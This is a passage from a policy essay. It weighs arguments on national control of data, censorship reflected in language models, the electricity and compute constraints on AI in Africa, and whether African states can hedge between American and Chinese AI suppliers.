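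Studying the models' internal activity doesn't settle the matter either. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared a small Qwen model with a Llama model. They found a pattern in Qwen linked to Communist Party narratives, and strengthening or weakening it changed how much the model censored itself. They also found a pattern in Llama linked to American exceptionalism, and strengthening it produced claims of American superiority. Models from both countries can have a national slant, but the method doesn't show when they acquired it.

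Tran is therefore partly right. Censored and scripted text does change models' answers, but the most visible difference, the refusals, is probably due more to rules about what a model may output. Sharing more data across borders would not remove those rules, and a refusal gives no answer rather than a hostile one. None of these researchers tested the last step of his argument, that conflicting answers make governments or citizens more hostile to one another.

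### One country's health records

De Freitas sees national control of data as a remedy, while Tran sees it as a danger once many countries adopt it. Brazil, for example, plans to develop language models in Brazilian Portuguese that reflect its own culture. De Freitas calls for this kind of work, but Tran lists Brazil's plan among the national efforts that contribute to fragmentation.

Suppose an African government orders hospitals to keep patient records on servers inside the country. De Freitas would see a chance to stop a familiar practice, in which a foreign company trains a diagnostic tool on local scans and sells it back. The government could demand a share of the profits or help local researchers build their own tool. That tool might also work better for local patients, since models often perform worse for people who are underrepresented in the training data.

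However, the same order could block another of his proposals, a regional data center shared by several countries, because most of them would have to store their records across a border. Storing data locally also might not keep foreign governments out. Tran notes that a 2018 American law, the CLOUD Act, lets US authorities demand data from American technology companies wherever they store it, and that Chinese security services have similar powers over Chinese organizations.

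Tran's argument would start with what others lose when records can't leave a country. Those records can't improve models built elsewhere, so foreign diagnostic tools would continue to work poorly for African patients. Tran himself complains that developing countries must use models that use too little of their national data. India has enough patients to train useful models at home, but a country of five million people probably doesn't. Diseases also cross borders, and an opinion piece in Fortune (2024) argued that preparing for the next pandemic requires data from abroad. It noted that restrictions on data flows had more than doubled between 2017 and 2021.

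Tran's larger fear hardly applies here, because chest X-rays don't contain political views on subjects like Taiwan. The order's main harm would be worse medicine and slower research. A government could avoid much of that harm by keeping the records under its own law while letting approved researchers, including foreign ones, analyze them under agreed conditions.

### Why storage is not control

Other critics think localization is too narrow a route to sovereignty. In *Digital Sovereignty in Africa*, a brief for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Soulé (2024) warns African states against equating the two. In 2021 Senegal moved government data from servers abroad to a national data center. The head of its digital agency said this would settle the question of digital sovereignty for good, though Huawei had built the center and a Chinese loan had paid for it. Soulé also mentions press reports that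 computers at the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters sent confidential data to Shanghai every night.

African Business' *Building AI on African terms* (2026) makes a related argument against calling data "the new oil". Data becomes valuable through the computers, standards and human labor that make it usable, so a country can store all its data at home and still leave the profitable work to foreigners. Broad localization rules may also cut local companies off from shared datasets they need.

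Both critics accept localization for some data. Soulé supports it for sensitive government data such as electoral records, and African Business also accepts it for security and health data. De Freitas would probably agree with much of this, since he insists that sovereignty doesn't mean isolation and asks for skills, datasets and infrastructure as well as control.

### How far the two papers can be reconciled

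The two papers conflict much less if we treat personal records and published text separately. De Freitas makes a good case for national control over medical, financial and electoral records, and that control doesn't affect the political opinions a model expresses. Tran's case against governments that censor or script what people can read is also good, because models learn from that text. A country could protect patients' records and still keep its internet open.

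De Freitas's plan for southern datasets could also help with Tran's problem. If African and Latin American institutions published more text in their own languages, they would add to the data shared by developers everywhere instead of dividing it, and state media would make up a smaller share of models' training data.

They still disagree about whether that common data was ever neutral. Tran worries about breaking up a global pool, though he admits it is full of contradictions. De Freitas thinks the pool already reflects the views of rich countries, and the American slant that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Llama gives him some support. Their views on China are harder to reconcile. De Freitas recommends China's cyber sovereignty as a model, while Tran sees it as a main source of the danger. The studies of Chinese models support Tran here. A government that copied China's controls would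 gain power over its citizens' information but none of the processing industry that de Freitas wants for the South.

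## How African states can position themselves

The data industry that de Freitas wants requires computers and a great deal of reliable electricity. Rim Berahab's October 2025 paper for the Policy Center for the New South is about this constraint. Africa mines many of the metals used in batteries and electronics, but it has weak grids and very little compute. African governments will also have to buy most of their chips and cloud services abroad for years, and other authors at the center write about the political problem of deciding how far to depend on American companies, Chinese ones or both.

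### AI as a saver and a user of electricity

Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment. Better forecasts of wind and sunshine let them keep fewer backup plants running and waste less renewable power. Berahab cites a Google DeepMind tool whose forecasts raised the value of wind power by 20 percent, and an IEA calculation that wasting one percentage point less of the world's renewable electricity in 2035 would avoid about 120 million tons of carbon dioxide.

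Berahab is cautious about many of these claims because they come from the companies that make or use the tools. Only 23 percent of transmission operators use AI in real-time operations. Sub-Saharan countries average more than 700 hours of power cuts a year, about 8 percent of the time, and a mistake in live control could bring down an already fragile grid. Berahab therefore advises African utilities to start with forecasting and maintenance planning. That seems right, though many older plants and lines lack the sensors that even these uses need.

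Making AI chips, training models and running them all use electricity. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 42 gigawatt hours over 14 weeks. (Berahab gives the chips' power as 10 megawatts, which would come to only about 20 gigawatt hours, so the higher total presumably includes the rest of the servers and the cooling.) A typical question to ChatGPT takes only about 0.3 watt hours, but people keep asking questions long after training ends.

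Berahab's main projection is that data centers' electricity use could more than double by 2030. The paper gives two sets of figures. In one, use rises from 460 terawatt hours in 2022, including cryptocurrency, to more than 1,000. In the other, it rises nearly fourfold, from 250 terawatt hours in an unstated year to 945. But Berahab also reports growth of 15 percent a year, which would put use at about 410 terawatt hours in 2024 if it reaches 945 in 2030. The 250 figure is probably from an earlier year, so "more than double" is the better description.

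The IEA's scenarios for data center electricity use in 2035 range from 700 to 1,700 terawatt hours, depending on how fast people adopt AI and how efficient the hardware becomes. That is a wide range for a government deciding on a power plant now, since many types take five to ten years to build. Better reporting by data center operators would narrow it somewhat. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (2025) describes a discussion of how international governance could help create measurement standards and reporting tools.

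### How little of it is in Africa

Canuto's brief equates 600 terawatt hours with the annual electricity use of 60 million homes, or about 10 megawatt hours each, which is an American level of use. Berahab's figures imply that a household in a lower-income country uses about 2.2 megawatt hours a year, so the same electricity would supply some 270 million such households. South Africa, one of Africa's largest users of electricity, consumes roughly 200 terawatt hours a year, so 600 terawatt hours would supply the whole country for about three years.

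Data centers used about 540 kilowatt-hours per person in the United States in 2024 and less than 1 in Africa. The IEA expects the US figure to pass 1,200 by 2030 and Africa's to reach just under 2. South Africa is an exception, with a projected figure of more than 25.

Five countries have most of Africa's data centers. Berahab puts computing capacity at about 350 megawatts in South Africa, 140 in Nigeria, 118 in Egypt, 79 in Kenya and 65 in Morocco. These add up to 752 megawatts, although the paper gives a total of more than 800. By comparison, a utility in Louisiana is adding 2,000 megawatts of gas-fired power for one customer, Meta.

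The African figures date from 2023, and some have surely changed a lot. Kenya's capacity grew by 84 percent a year between 2018 and 2022, though it started from only a few megawatts. Most of the capacity announced across the continent was still under construction, and Berahab warns that problems with financing, permits or power could delay it. Even if all five countries had tripled their capacity since 2023, they would together have about 2,300 megawatts, not much more than the Louisiana plants.

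Electricity is one of several obstacles, and for some purposes it isn't the main one. GPT-4's training drew about 18 megawatts on average, and Morocco alone had more than three times that much data center capacity in 2023. But ordinary data centers mostly hold servers for banks, telephone companies and government offices. Training a model like GPT-4 takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, the money to buy them and engineers who know how to use them. Fewer than 3 percent of African graduates specialize in engineering, computing or energy.

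Running an existing model for local users takes much less computing power than training a new one. A hospital network or tax office could run an open-weight model on a small cluster of chips. Berahab suggests projects on this scale: small modular data centers, renewable-powered computing close to users, and cloud facilities that several countries share. Berahab accepts that African countries may need to rent AI from global providers in the short term.

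### From minerals to industry

Berahab proposes a longer, three-part route out of dependence. Countries would first connect their grids and data networks, using regional power pools and the African Continental Free Trade Area. They would refine their own cobalt, platinum-group metals and rare earths, then make batteries and components, and eventually assemble AI hardware. They would also train engineers and regulators, and let companies test new systems under supervision before wider use.

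The regional part matters most, because no African country's market is large enough to support a competitive components industry alone. It is also a long way off. Berahab describes the free trade area's rules on digital trade as embryonic, and the power pools lack transmission lines. Importing a large transformer can take more than 30 months, and prices have more than doubled since 2018 as utilities everywhere compete for them.

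The link between Africa's minerals and AI is weaker than the paper suggests. Cobalt and manganese go mainly into batteries and steel, and carmakers buy far more batteries than data centers do. In Berahab's figures, data centers' likely share of world demand in 2030 is highest for gallium, at 11 percent, compared with 3 percent for rare earths and 2 percent for silicon. If a government restricted cobalt exports, it would hurt electric carmakers long before it affected AI companies.

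Gallium is a better example of how minerals give a country power over electronics. After China restricted exports, the price outside China doubled within six months. China had this power because it dominates refining, and a country that only mines has no comparable control.

Berahab also notes that the Democratic Republic of Congo produces over 70 percent of the world's cobalt but captures less than 10 percent of the value of battery manufacturing. The comparison is a little unfair, since cobalt is only one ingredient and much of a battery's value comes from making the cells. Refining cobalt would raise the country's share somewhat, and battery factories would raise it more. Africa also needs batteries to store solar power. Berahab's plan makes sense for the battery industry, but it would do little by itself to give African countries more compute.

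### The center's case for not choosing sides

Foreign companies run most of Africa's largest data centers. Berahab names Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Huawei, which often work with local telephone companies. Berahab worries about the American restrictions on advanced chips because African governments would have no alternative if a supplier cut them off. The usual answer is hedging, which means keeping useful ties with rival powers so as not to depend on one of them. Several of the center's 2026 publications recommend hedging or describe its benefits, but those discussed here are about diplomacy, trade and investment rather than AI.

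De Freitas makes the general case for hedging in *Strategic Hedging as Rational Diplomacy*, which EconPapers lists among the center's policy briefs on trade. An October 2026 abstract from the center, evidently for this brief, calls hedging rational "when it preserves a worthwhile choice at a tolerable cost" and respects existing commitments. It draws on research about Latin America.

The rule is useful because it accounts for the cost of hedging. Suppose, to invent an example, that a second cloud provider would cost a government an extra $10 million a year, and that losing its only provider would cost $200 million. A second provider that could take over completely would be worth paying for if the chance of a cutoff was above 5 percent a year. A government that thought a cutoff much less likely should spend the money on something else.

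The center's *Morocco as a Connector State* (2026) presents Morocco as a successful connector state, a country that profits from trade and investment links with several rival blocs. Morocco's economy outside farming has grown by an average of 4.4 percent a year since 2022, about 1.3 points above its historical average, and by 4.8 percent since 2024. Morocco also attracted more foreign investment, particularly from China, as companies rearranged their supply chains.

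In its summary, the paper mostly attributes Morocco's growth to causes other than the approach its subtitle calls "A Winning Strategy in a Fragmented World". Investment is close to 30 percent of GDP, and public spending has driven much of the recovery. Money from Moroccans abroad and better prices for exports relative to imports also helped. None of these depends on good relations with both Washington and Beijing. According to the summary, imports absorb part of the benefit, and the growth may lack "a sufficiently durable anchor" unless private investment and productivity rise.

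Karim El Aynaoui, the center's executive president, is one of the paper's five authors, according to the center's page for the French version, *La stratégie de l'État connecteur*. He also has close ties to state-controlled OCP. An author in his position had less reason to include the doubts in the text than the praise in the title, so the doubts probably deserve more weight.

In an October 2026 article for the Policy Center for the New South, Florent Parmentier applies the same idea to companies. He argues that African firms' main challenge is to keep several strategic options open, and uses OCP and the port of Tanger Med together as one of three models. OCP's ties to the center call for the same caution here.

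In the center's November 2026 brief *Geopolitics and Foreign Investment in Africa*, Hafez Ghanem argues more generally that geopolitical tension could help Africa attract more foreign investment and get more jobs and growth from it. Recent experience is mixed. Gopaldas (2025) reports that foreign direct investment in Africa jumped by 75 percent in 2024 while it fell worldwide, but he calls the flows lumpy and uncertainty "the enemy of investment flows". Investment in Africa fell by 42 percent in the first half of 2025, according to Africa Briefing's *Africa's FDI sinks 42% amid global chill*, while it rose by 12 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean and by 7 percent in developing Asia.

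Investment rose 75 percent and then fell 42 percent, which left it almost where it began. These swings don't refute Ghanem, who writes only about what could happen, but great-power rivalry clearly doesn't bring Africa investment by itself. Investors in data centers also want reliable power, which diplomacy can't supply.

### What governments joined in 2026

In 2026, Morocco spread its AI partnerships across countries, much as it does its trade. It joined the US-led AI Opportunity Partnership and also works with the French developer Mistral. In Shanghai, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation at China's initiative.

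Membership in such groupings is a poor measure of dependence, because a government can sign a declaration with one country and buy its servers from another. Contracts and export licenses matter more because they can determine who may use the chips, which company maintains the data center and whether the government can move its data to another provider. A country that joined both groupings but stored all its data with one company would still be vulnerable to a cutoff.

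The parts of an AI system also come from different countries. Working with Mistral makes Morocco less dependent on American and Chinese models, but American companies dominate the design of the chips that models run on, so Washington could still stop future chip deliveries.

### Whether hedging can last

In an October 2026 lecture in Beijing, which appears in Huxiu's *巴西大选胶着，谁上台都绕不开的“对冲”难题* (2026), the Brazilian international relations scholar Matias Spektor said that other countries have less room to hedge when Washington and Beijing cooperate and more when they clash. He gave the dispute over AI governance as one example. If the two powers agreed on common rules, other countries would have little choice but to follow them. While they disagree, each needs supporters and may offer them something in return.

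Australia, by contrast, found hedging harder as the rivalry grew, according to an analysis from Air University, the US Air Force's school for officers. Australia is a close American ally, and China became its largest trading partner in 2007. Both accounts could be right, because moderate rivalry produces competing offers while severe rivalry produces demands for loyalty. Allies are likely to face those demands first. Most African states have no American alliance to protect, so Morocco, which the United States named a major non-NATO ally in 2004, has more to lose than they do.

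If Washington sought the kind of guarantees it seeks in the Gulf, an African government could have to remove Huawei equipment from a data center before American chips arrived. Gulf states can offer capital and cheap energy in return for chips. A country with 65 megawatts of capacity has much less to bargain with, and losing its order would barely affect a supplier.

Valuable minerals or a useful location may improve a country's position, but they also attract pressure. Luis Simón and Fabio Figiaconi, among the few scholars to study how great powers respond to hedging, concentrate on "high-value" hedgers, states whose location or capabilities make them important to both sides. Congo has cobalt and Morocco has subsea cables to Europe, so both might get better offers than their neighbors, but also sterner warnings.

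Technical lock-in develops more slowly. Engineers write software for one provider's cloud and staff learn its tools, so switching becomes more expensive every year. A second provider that a government never uses soon stops being a real alternative. The academic article *Strategic hedging by smaller powers* likewise argues that scholars and governments have idealized hedging in foreign policy, when it is neither free nor easy.

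Domestic politics can also make hedging difficult. *Hedging under hegemony* (2025) looks for domestic explanations of why only a few governments in Latin America and the Caribbean have managed to hedge. According to Spektor, Brazil relies on the United States for security but exports about three times as much to China. Before October's presidential runoff, Lula promised to keep ties with both, while Flávio Bolsonaro leaned toward Washington on security but did not want to cut trade with China. The center's *Brazil's Election and Global South Autonomy* calls autonomy fragile if every change of government reopens the question. A data center lasts longer than a presidential term, so a new president may inherit suppliers that no longer suit the country's foreign policy.

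Supporters of hedging have some good answers. In *America, China and the Competition for the Global South*, written for the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, Derek Grossman (2026) doubts that closer business with China means a break with the United States and describes Beijing's interests in Africa as still mainly economic. If Washington accepts that view, it has less reason to punish African governments for buying Chinese equipment. Yang (2026) reports in *Is it wiser for middle powers 'not to take sides'* that speakers at a Beijing event also said hedging would give other countries more autonomy. That advice from Beijing is not disinterested, because China benefits when America's partners hedge.

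Open-weight models partly reduce lock-in because a government can move its own copy to another provider, though it still has to find chips to run it. It can also make switching cheaper by including standard data formats, the right to export everything and training for local staff in its contracts. These terms are easy to get when several suppliers want the contract, but hard to add later.

The hardest objection to answer is that African states have little bargaining power. The Brazilian scholar Ana Saggioro Garcia recommends ties with many powers rather than a new division into two blocs. But in *Global South Representation Won't Fix the World Order Without Power Redistribution* (Garcia, 2026), she warns that a world with more great powers may keep the old hierarchies. African governments could gain bargaining power by buying together, as Berahab's regional plan implies. Hedging country by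 country works against this, because neighbors that build on different clouds, such as Huawei's and Amazon's, will find it harder to share a data center or negotiate as a group.

Several governments in a region could hedge together by sharing two data centers with different suppliers and keeping copies of essential records in both, which few of them could afford alone. They would first have to agree on common rules and build power lines to connect the sites. Until then, a country with a large market, such as South Africa, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft already operate, can play suppliers off against one another much more easily than a small country.
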